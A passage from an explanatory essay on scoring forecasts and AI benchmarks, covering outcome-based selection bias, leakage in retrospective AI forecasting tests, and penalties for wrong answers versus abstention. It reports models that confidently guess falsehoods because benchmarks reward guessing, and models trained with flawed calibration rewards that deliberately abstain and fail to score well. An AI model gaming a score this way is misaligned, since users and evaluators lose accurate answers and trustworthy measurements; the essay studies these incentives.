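|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1, of which only a third, about 0.7, was predictable and the rest was good luck. The perfect forecaster is therefore too low by about 1.4 on average, while the extremist is too high by only about 1.1.

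Asking for a full probability distribution instead of a single number doesn't help. On the logarithmic score, where lower is better here, the perfect forecaster scored 1.22 on all outcomes and the extremist scored 5.90. On the largest outcomes alone, the extremist did better, with 1.88 against the perfect forecaster's 2.30.

Lerch and colleagues found that the extremist, who adds 2.5 to every forecast, beats the perfect forecaster on the largest outcomes only if luck matters a lot. According to the formulas behind their simulation, luck must account for more than about 61% of the variance for the extremist to have the lower squared error. A forecaster who added only 0.5 would still win if luck accounted for just 20%. Better information reduces how far a forecaster can exaggerate and still win, but some exaggeration helps unless the forecasts have no error.

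### Growth and inflation in the United States

The same researchers looked for the effect in real forecasts of US economic growth and inflation for each quarter from early 1985 to mid-2011. The forecasts came from four models. The simplest predicted each measure from its own recent values, and a more flexible version let the relationships and the amount of uncertainty change over time. The other two also used unemployment and interest rates.

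They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which extends the Brier score to quantities. A forecast of inflation implies a probability F(z) that inflation will be z or less, for every possible value of z. Each of these probabilities has a Brier score once the actual value y is known, and the CRPS adds them all up:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y turned out to be z or less, and 0 otherwise.

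The researchers then repeated the comparison on the most extreme tenth of the quarters, those with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%.

| CRPS (lower is better) | All quarters, simple model | All quarters, flexible model | Extreme quarters, simple model | Extreme quarters, flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, current quarter | 0.330 | 0.292 | 0.654 | 0.659 |
| Growth, a year ahead | 0.359 | 0.329 | 0.870 | 0.970 |
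| Inflation, current quarter | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| Inflation, a year ahead | 0.187 | 0.156 | 0.157 | 0.179 |

The flexible model scores better in every row when all quarters are counted, but worse in every row when only the extreme ones are. (One of the larger models did better still on high inflation, with 0.203 and 0.147.) On the extreme quarters, all four models also appear to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

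The case study is weaker evidence than the simulation. A tenth of the period is only about eleven quarters, and a gap such as 0.654 against 0.659 could easily be luck. Nobody knows the true probabilities for the US economy, so the flexible model's better record over the whole period is the only reason to think the ranking from the extreme quarters is wrong.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

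A judge may have good reasons to care more about floods than about ordinary years. She can emphasize them safely by putting the weights on the questions instead of the answers. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The weight w(z) depends on the threshold z, which the judge chooses in advance, and not on the outcome y. Each threshold defines a yes-no question, such as whether the river will rise above five meters. The Brier score is proper for each of these questions, and a sum of proper scores with fixed weights is also proper.

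If the judge cares about only one threshold, the level at which the river floods, the score is the Brier score for "Will it flood?" across all years, including dry ones. The honest forecaster then gets 0.09 and the alarmist 0.90. With more thresholds, the judge can also reward forecasters for distinguishing minor floods from severe ones.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a score that counted only thresholds above 1.64 ranked the forecasters correctly again. The perfect forecaster got 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better. In the economic data, a score limited to extreme thresholds put the flexible model back in first place. For current growth it scored 0.052, against 0.062 for the simple model, and it led on inflation by 0.018 to 0.026. It tied for first on growth a year ahead.

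Threshold-weighted scores are less useful for detecting which of two forecasters is better. Lerch and colleagues found in further simulations that these scores generally had no more statistical power than ordinary ones, and often had less. The Neyman-Pearson lemma partly explains why. It shows that if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test of which one it is uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to everything that happened. Tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score come close to this, while a weighted score discards some of the evidence.

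Very high thresholds can also favor forecasters who underestimate the risk, because the event may never occur in the data. If a flood has a 1% chance each year, there is an 82% chance that none will happen in 20 years. If none does, a forecaster who always said 0% will score slightly better than one who correctly said 1%. In one of the simulations, extreme outcomes were more common than a normal distribution implies, but as the researchers raised the threshold, their tests increasingly favored the forecaster who underestimated them. The accurate forecaster still has the better expected score, but the judge may need centuries of data to see it.

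### Forecasts that are a single number

Many forecasts are just one number, such as 12 millimeters of rain. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious repair for these, but Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, found one. Taggart, who works at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, splits the squared error into a part for values below a threshold a and a part for values above it. If x is the forecast and y the outcome, the upper part is

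S₂ = (y − a)²·1{y ≥ a} − (x − a)²·1{x ≥ a} − 2(y − x)(x − a)·1{x ≥ a}

The formula is easier to read case by case.

| | Upper part of the squared error |
|---|---|
| Forecast and outcome both below a | 0 |
| Forecast and outcome both above a | (x − y)² |
| Outcome above a, forecast below | (y − a)² |
| Forecast above a, outcome below | (x − a)² + 2(x − a)(a − y) |

The last row stops people from exaggerating. If a day has a 10% chance of 60 mm of rain and a 90% chance of none, the honest forecast is the average, 6 mm. If the judge looks only at days with at least 20 mm, a forecast of 60 has a squared error of 0, while the honest forecast has a squared error of 2,916. With Taggart's score and a threshold of 20 mm, the forecast of 60 has an expected score of 2,880, because it is badly wrong on the dry days, and the honest forecast has an expected score of 160. Any other forecast up to 20 mm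 would also get 160, so the judge should look at the lower part as well.

In a synthetic example from Taggart, two systems have almost the same average squared error, but the split shows that one is better for values below 10 and the other for those above. An agency that cares about heavy rain could use the split to choose between them without creating an incentive to exaggerate forecasts.

Taggart shows that forecasters can also exploit a rule that selects cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes. Suppose an agency compares systems A and B on every case where at least one of them forecast 20 mm or more, and B's developers can see A's forecasts. If A forecasts 5 mm and B's honest forecast is 15 mm, the case won't count. If B forecasts 20 mm instead, the case counts, and B's expected squared error is lower than A's by 75. If A's forecasts alone decided which cases count, B could no longer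 gain this way, but A's developers could avoid the comparison by never forecasting 20 mm or more.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists have argued since 1884 about which cases to count. That spring, Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether conditions would favor tornadoes in each of 18 districts, usually twice a day. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the combined results.

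| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Of Finley's 2,803 forecasts, 2,708 were right (28 of "tornado" and 2,680 of "no tornado"), an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months after he published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who knew nothing about the weather could have reached 98.2% by always saying "no tornado".

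Judging Finley only on the 51 tornadoes would be no better. He forecast 28 of them, or 55%, and anyone could score 100% by always predicting a tornado. Gilbert proposed a compromise, which leaves out only the cases where Finley forecast no tornado and none occurred:

ratio of verification = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) = 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228

With this ratio, always saying "no" scores 0, and always saying "yes" scores only 0.018. Correct "no" forecasts on thousands of quiet days no longer inflate the score. Other meteorologists reinvented the ratio in 1949 and again in 1975, and it is still widely used as the threat score or critical success index.

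Dropping the correct negatives loses information, though. A forecaster with Finley's 28 hits, 72 false alarms and 23 misses, but only 77 correct negatives instead of his 2,680, would get the same ratio of 0.228. If she had placed her 100 warnings at random among her 200 occasions, she would have expected 100 × 51/200 = 25.5 hits, so her 28 are hardly evidence of skill. Finley would have expected only 1.8 hits by chance.

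Gilbert recognized that his ratio depended on how common the event was, so he proposed a second measure that subtracts the hits expected by chance from both the top and the bottom of the fraction. On this measure, Finley scores (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216 and the other forecaster scores 0.026. The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested taking the share of tornadoes that were forecast and subtracting the share of quiet occasions that had a false alarm, which gives Finley 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, adjusted Finley's accuracy for chance and got 0.355, which CAWCR's weather verification page, *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, describes as a 36% improvement on random forecasts. A forecaster who always says "no" scores 0 on all these measures.

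The measures also differ in how likely a tornado must be before a forecaster should issue a warning. To maximize accuracy, he should forecast a tornado only if its chance is above 50%. An extra warning raises Gilbert's first ratio if the odds of a tornado, p / (1 − p), are higher than the ratio itself, which at Finley's level means a chance above about 19%. For Peirce's measure, any chance above the average of 1.8% is enough, because catching one of the 51 tornadoes counts as much as avoiding 54 false alarms. Peirce's measure in effect weights the cases by outcome. If a judge applied the same weights to a Brier score, a forecaster who believed there was a 1.8% chance of a tornado should report 50%.

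This isn't a fault if the forecaster can only say yes or no, and the weights match the harm done by each kind of error. Murphy quotes Nichols, who argued in 1890 that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not justify an ordinary weather forecast. But the harm depends on who is using the forecasts, and none of these formulas includes it. A probability forecast avoids this problem because each user can apply their own threshold.

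Finley's table also has a selection problem that no formula can fix. He had more than 800 reporting stations, but he admitted they were too few to cover the districts. If nobody reported a tornado that occurred, a correct warning was counted as a false alarm, or a miss was counted as a correct negative.

### Economists who called the extremes

Newspapers and investors often seek out whoever predicted the last crash. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that an accurate prediction of an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments, and economists' forecasts from a regular *Wall Street Journal* survey. In the survey, as Lerch and colleagues summarize it, economists who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse over all outcomes.

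*The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from Fang's university, NYU Stern, explains that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls. For example, suppose the outcome has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and each economist gets a private signal equal to the outcome plus an error, also with a variance of 1. Half of the variation in the signal is noise, so the best forecast is half the signal. An economist who overreacts reports the whole signal.

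| | Careful economist | Overreacting economist |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error, all outcomes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average squared error, if the outcome is 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Chance of a forecast within 0.5, if the outcome is 2 | 16% | 38% |

The overreacting economist does better only when the outcome is above 1.73 or below −1.73, which happens about 8% of the time, but people remember those occasions. If the two types are equally common, an economist who correctly called an outcome of 2 has a 71% chance of being the overreacting type.

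This conclusion depends on everyone having equally good information. An economist whose signal had a tenth as much error variance, and who used it correctly, would come within 0.5 of an outcome of 2 about 86% of the time. A correct extreme call can therefore come from excellent information or from poor judgment, and we can't tell which from the call alone. Forecasts from ordinary years would help us tell, because the overreacting economist would have made many extreme predictions that failed.

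The survey evidence is suggestive but limited. A post on the finance blog Daily Speculations objects that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the measure of success was new. Three years contain few independent surprises, and an economist who always expects high inflation can look very good or very bad for the whole period. However, the overall record included the extreme outcomes, which should make people who did well on the extremes look better overall. The overlap therefore can't explain a negative relationship between accuracy on the extremes and overall accuracy.

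In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) warns against seeking an entrepreneur's advice because of one big success, which may be a single hit among many failures. He adds that luck can lead to more luck, since a firm that had a lucky year starts the next one with an advantage. Even a series of successes may therefore be weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems.

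Journalists may make this worse through their choice of experts. Lerch and colleagues cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, which found that those who received more media attention were less accurate. Experts who "know one big thing" tended to make more extreme and less accurate predictions than those who know many little things.

### Testing AI systems on questions from the past

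To avoid waiting years for results, researchers often test AI forecasters on questions whose answers are already known. The AI system gets only information from before a certain date and has to predict what happened next. Researchers can unintentionally select questions by outcome when they build such a test.

Suppose 100 questions written at the start of 2025 have the form "Will X happen by the end of 2030?", and each event has a 5% chance of happening in any year if it hasn't happened already. A question resolves "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it can't resolve "no" until the end of 2030. A researcher who collects all the resolved questions would expect to find the following.

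| Date of the test | Resolved yes | Resolved no |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 5 | 0 |
| End of 2027 | 14 | 0 |
| End of 2030 | 26 | 74 |

The correct forecast at the start was 26% for every question. In a test from 2025 or 2027, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.54, while an AI system that says "yes" to everything gets a perfect 0. This happens because the researcher sees only the events that happened, as in the flood example.

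Paleka and colleagues found such questions in two published tests. One contained questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of its questions were included only because the event had happened early. In the other, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew when they had been resolved.

Small shares like these can matter. If a system forecasts 100% instead of 30% on 3.8% of the questions, all of which resolve yes, its average Brier score improves by almost 0.019. That is slightly more than the superforecasters' estimated lead over the market price on ForecastBench. A general tendency to answer "yes" would have the same effect, even if the system didn't work out that it was taking a test.

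The bias can also go the other way, depending on which answer can be known early. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026. If a 2025 test includes the question, the answer must be no, because only her death could have settled it by then.

Questions that AI systems write from news articles have a similar bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in advance, so the details suggest that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on one set of questions written from news, without giving it any articles. It reached up to 80% accuracy on questions with four options,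 where guessing would get 25%. On questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, its accuracy was only 55% and 59%. The model had no information about the events, so it was probably picking up clues in the wording.

Some researchers add slightly altered versions of the questions, changed so that the answer is the opposite. This balances the yes and no answers, but the questions may still be too specific for anyone to have asked them before the event.

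Paleka and colleagues haven't shown that any published claim about AI forecasters is wrong, and they acknowledge that these faults might not change the ranking if every system gained equally from them. But systems probably differ in how readily they predict "yes", so some may gain more than others.

Live tests can have the same problem if someone looks at the results early. The previous section's comparison of superforecasters with market prices used 57 questions that had resolved by August 2026. Any with a later deadline were included only because they resolved early. Subtracting the market's score doesn't remove the bias. If the market price implied 20% and an entrant forecast 30%, an early "yes" puts the entrant ahead by 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15, even if 20% was the right forecast.

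### Choosing the cases in advance

Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. For questions with a deadline, this usually means the deadline must have passed. This rule would exclude the question about Sudan from any test before 2036, whether or not a war had begun.

This is an example of a general rule. Choosing or weighting questions by what people knew beforehand leaves honest reporting optimal, but choosing them by their outcomes does not. If a weight depends only on information available at the time of the forecast, it is a fixed number from the forecaster's point of view. Multiplying her expected score by a fixed number doesn't change which report gives the best result. If the weight depends on the outcome, it changes how much each possible outcome contributes to the expected score, so her best report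 moves toward the outcomes with more weight. (Removing test items after seeing which ones the AI systems failed also breaks this rule.)

Taggart's rainfall example adds the condition that the judge's choice of cases must not depend on forecasts that the contestants can adjust to get cases into or out of the comparison. Lerch and colleagues note that grouping cases by forecast is fine for checking calibration, for instance by measuring how often it rained when a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain. It becomes a problem when the forecasts determine which cases count in a contest.

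The rule still allows a judge to concentrate on dangerous situations. In 1887 Hazen, a critic of Finley's, distinguished the chance of a tornado on an ordinary day from the chance on about 50 special days a year when tornadoes were very likely. A judge could have picked out such days from the morning weather map, before anyone knew what would happen, and scored every forecast for them. Quiet days would then no longer have dominated the average, and Finley would have had no reason to exaggerate, because dangerous days without a tornado would still have counted.

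Under the rule, a test in 2026 can't include a question with a 2030 deadline, so tests that give quick results contain mostly short-range questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that success on these may not carry over to long-range forecasting.

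## Should an AI system lose points for declining to answer?

An AI system that is allowed to say "I don't know" can improve its average by skipping hard questions, just as a human forecaster can. But many tests of AI systems score an abstention (a refusal to answer) no better than a wrong answer, so the system might as well guess.

Suppose a system is asked 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of getting each of the first 40 right, a 60% chance on each of the next 30, and a 10% chance on each of the last 30. The table shows the expected results of three policies.

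| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy over all questions | Accuracy over attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 59 | 41 | 59% | 59% |
| Skip the last 30 | 56 | 14 | 56% | 80% |
| Answer only the first 40 | 38 | 2 | 38% | 95% |

The system has the same knowledge in every row. Accuracy over all questions is highest when the system answers everything, even though guessing on the last 30 produces 27 wrong answers and three right ones. Accuracy over attempted questions is highest in the last row, where the system answers only 40 questions, but its expected accuracy would still be 95% if it answered just one of those 40.

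### Scoring with a confidence threshold

A judge can avoid both problems by choosing a threshold t between 0 and 1. She gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the system has a chance q of being right, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when q is greater than t, so the system gains by answering only when it is more than t confident. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. At a threshold of zero, wrong answers aren't penalized, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

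| Expected total score | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 59 | 18 | −64 |
| Skip the last 30 | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| Answer only the first 40 | 38 | 36 | 32 |

The best policy now depends on the threshold, as it should. The 30 questions that the system has a 60% chance of getting right are worth answering at a threshold of 50% but not at 75%.

The threshold should depend on what errors and abstentions cost the user. Suppose that, compared with a right answer, a wrong one costs C and an abstention costs D, because someone else has to deal with the question. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − q)C, which is less than D when

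q > 1 − D/C

If a wrong answer from a company's chatbot costs $200 on average and passing the question to an employee costs $20, the chatbot should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. If passing the question on costs $100, that threshold falls to 50%. The cost of passing a question on should include the cost of the employee's own mistakes. If declining costs as much as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the system should always guess. Only users in that position should judge a system by its accuracy over all questions.

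Users have different costs, so a judge may want to average over many thresholds. She can first multiply each score by 1 − t, which keeps the penalty below 1 without changing when it pays to answer. Suppose the system reports a confidence r and answers whenever r is above the threshold. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score on a question is

½ × (1 if its answer is right, 0 if wrong) − ½ × (Brier score of r)

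Since the Brier score is strictly proper, the system gets its highest expected score by reporting its true confidence, q. That expected score is q²/2, so greater knowledge also raises it.

### The argument that benchmarks reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary grading helps explain why language models confidently state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

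Kalai and colleagues argue in two steps. A language model first learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it has rarely seen. They derive a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

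Developers could teach the model to say "I don't know" when they train it further, but they also want it to do well on benchmarks. If a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, however uncertain the model is. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" always earns 0.

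Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below an answer that is fair but contains a falsehood.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that additional tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. It proposes that each question's instructions on those benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence threshold for answering. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 points for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams, including earlier versions of the SAT, have used similar penalties. If the instructions state the threshold, one model can be the best at every threshold. If they don't, a cautious model will score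 best under some hidden thresholds and a model that guesses more will score best under others.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, illustrates the problem by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. The first three rows below come from the post, and the others are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Which ranks first |
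|---|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy over all questions) | 22% | 24% | o4-mini |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| Declined | 52% | 1% | |
| Accuracy over attempted questions | 46% | 24% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| Score per 100 questions, t = 0.5 | −4 | −51 | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| Score per 100 questions, t = 0.75 | −56 | −201 | gpt-5-thinking-mini |

Per 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, with two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. Only about 4% of the additional answers were right, so o4-mini ranks first only if the threshold is below about 4%. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on fewer than half of the questions it attempted, so at a threshold of 50% it would have scored higher by declining every question.

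### Objections to penalizing wrong answers

The comparison doesn't prove that benchmarks caused the guessing, since the two models differ in many other ways. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination without separating them empirically. If incentives turn out to matter little, changing the benchmarks would do less to reduce hallucination, but accuracy would still be the wrong basis for choosing between these two models when errors have serious consequences.

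Three of the paper's four authors listed OpenAI as their employer, and the company had just released a model that ranked below its predecessor on accuracy. OpenAI therefore stood to benefit from a different metric, though this does not affect the paper's arithmetic.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that the change could greatly increase costs, and that users would soon leave if ChatGPT admitted ignorance on even 30% of questions, according to Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*. He may be right about some users, but a user who prefers a guess can set the stated threshold to zero. The share of questions a model declines also depends on how hard they are. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions on SimpleQA, but that test is hard for these models, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use.

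A penalty can also be too high for work that someone will check anyway. If a programmer's tests easily catch most faulty code, C is small and the threshold should be low. Kalai and colleagues want to add confidence targets to SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix software, but the same target would not suit every software team. They accept that thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary, because the real harm of an error differs between applications.

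They also concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are too few categories. A biography with one false date is better than one that is false throughout. A model can also express doubt by leaving out a detail or asking a question, which none of the three categories covers.

### Curves of error against coverage

If a system reports its confidence in each answer, the judge can sort the answers by confidence and calculate coverage and selective risk at every possible threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system would answer at that threshold. For ordinary right-or-wrong errors, *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk as the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage gives a curve. In the example at the start of the section, the error rate is 5% at 40% coverage, 20% at 70% and 41%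 at 100%.

A user can read the best cutoff for her own threshold t from the curve, because the average score per question is

coverage × (1 − risk/(1 − t))

At t = 0.75, this gives 0.32 at 40% coverage and 0.14 at 70%, as before.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. They propose a different area, AUGRC, which replaces selective risk with the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. An example with ten questions shows how the two measures can conflict.

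| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, counting from its most confident answer | 1st and 10th | 4th, 5th and 7th |
| Accuracy if it answers everything | 80% | 70% |
| Chance that a right answer has more confidence than a wrong one | 50% | 48% |
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.242 |
| AUGRC | 0.110 | 0.170 |

A makes fewer errors, and its confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones slightly better, yet B has the better AURC. A's most confident answer is wrong, so its selective risk is 100% when it answers one question, 50% when it answers two, and 33% when it answers three. These high figures dominate the average. A user who planned to accept only the most confident answer would be right to avoid A, but few people would use a system that way.

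Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of measuring confidence on six data sets. Switching from the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) to the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) substantially changed how the 13 ranked on five of the data sets. Both areas measure how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Neither depends on whether the system ever declines, so a system can score very well on either while answering every question.

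### AA-Omniscience and its 2026 results

The best-known current benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its first version, which had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models had to answer from memory, without searching the internet. The instructions told them to answer only if confident, and said that it was better to decline than to be wrong. The main score is

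index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Partly right answers and abstentions count as 0, so the threshold is 50%.

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A system that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation, but add that no model came close to declining everything, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. Still, if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the other 33 models were no better on these questions than a system that never answered.

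A separate figure, the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't get right. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter article, reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%. The model therefore answered 88% of the remaining 46% wrongly, or about 40% of all questions. The article mistakenly describes the hallucination rate as the share of all answers that are wrong, but correct and wrong answers would then add up to 142%.

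In 2026 the most accurate models often did not lead the index. In April, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but came third on the index with 20 points, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. By November 1, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had replaced some of these results, using a revised question set. A different model now led on each of the three measures. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon the best net score, the new name for the index. The shares of right and wrong answers for two of these models can be estimated from the published figures.

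| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Carbon is the better choice for a user whose threshold is above about 35%, and Fable 5.1 is better below that. Argon had a low hallucination rate, but it also had less knowledge, or at least gave fewer answers. It was not among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

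The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide, because a model can reach 0% by declining every question. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first on the index.

The company nevertheless uses the hallucination rate in its overall ranking of AI models, the Intelligence Index. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* listed a weight of 10% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. This combination can penalize a model for learning. With the figures for Fable 5.1 above, a model earns 6.8 points for accuracy and about 1.6 for its hallucination rate of 69%, or 8.4 in total. If it then learned the answers to every question it had declined, its accuracy would rise to 78%. But all of its remaining failures would be wrong answers, so its hallucination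 rate would be 100%. It would earn 7.8 points for accuracy and none for its hallucination rate, so its total would fall even though it made no additional errors. Its net score would rise from 46 to 56.

The other eight benchmarks in the Intelligence Index mostly measure whether a system completed a task, and none has a separate component that rewards declining to answer over failing. So the change that Kalai and colleagues asked for affects only a small part of this ranking.

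Models seem to decline more often than they used to. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 88%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% on a somewhat different set of questions. The benchmark may have encouraged this change, but Google could also have been responding to customers.

### Do models respond when the scoring changes?

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models in the prompt how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, with penalties of up to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. But the models declined about as often at high penalties as at low ones. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

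The researchers then asked each model for its confidence and applied the threshold rule themselves, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions, this raised each of the ten listed models' average score for penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty.

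Wang, Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' confidence contains useful information that the models don't act on. The evidence from this test is weaker than it looks, because all ten scores were still below zero after the correction, and any model could have scored zero by declining every question. Many of the models were also badly overconfident. GPT-4.1-mini's reported confidence averaged 91% and was off by an average of 84 percentage points. So some of the gain may have come just from making the models answer fewer questions.

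A model's confidence can affect which questions it declines. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions that it could decline. A measure of its confidence predicted which ones it declined about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or other possible predictors did. A model could decline based on confidence and still ignore the threshold in its instructions if it used a fairly fixed threshold of its own.

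Training can change that threshold, but early attempts to teach a model to follow different thresholds failed. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu and colleagues stated a random threshold t in each training question and used the penalty t/(1 − t). He, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that the model behaved almost the same whatever the threshold was.

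He and colleagues, a team mostly from ByteDance, traced the failure to a step in the training method. The model writes several responses to each question, and the method calculates each one's reward by subtracting the group's average score from its score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of four responses are right and two are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a penalty of 9, they are 1, 1, −9 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. In both cases the right answers get a reward of +1 and the wrong ones get −1, so the model can't learn from the size of the penalty.

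The researchers removed the division. This restored the signal but allowed questions with very high penalties to dominate training, so they gradually scaled down the scores for high thresholds during training. They tested a small model on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with the older methods hardly changed as the threshold rose.

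This is good evidence that scoring can change behavior if the training method preserves the penalty. But the model was still too confident. When users asked for 90% accuracy, it was right on about 81% of the questions it attempted.

Badly designed scores can also train a model to fail deliberately. Suppose a model is rewarded only for reporting its confidence accurately, as measured by the Brier score. If it reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, its expected score is 0.21, where lower is better. If it says "I don't know", which counts as a wrong answer, and reports zero confidence, it gets a perfect 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models trained with some rewards of this kind did abstain in this way, as their accuracy fell. The averaged threshold score described earlier avoids the problem by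 giving credit for right answers. An honest model's expected score is then q²/2, while a model that fails deliberately gets zero.

### Photographs that nobody can read

The burden of abstention is easier to see in medicine, where a person has to deal with each declined case. AI systems examine photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes for signs of retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Some photographs are too poor to grade, often because the patient has a small pupil or a cloudy lens.

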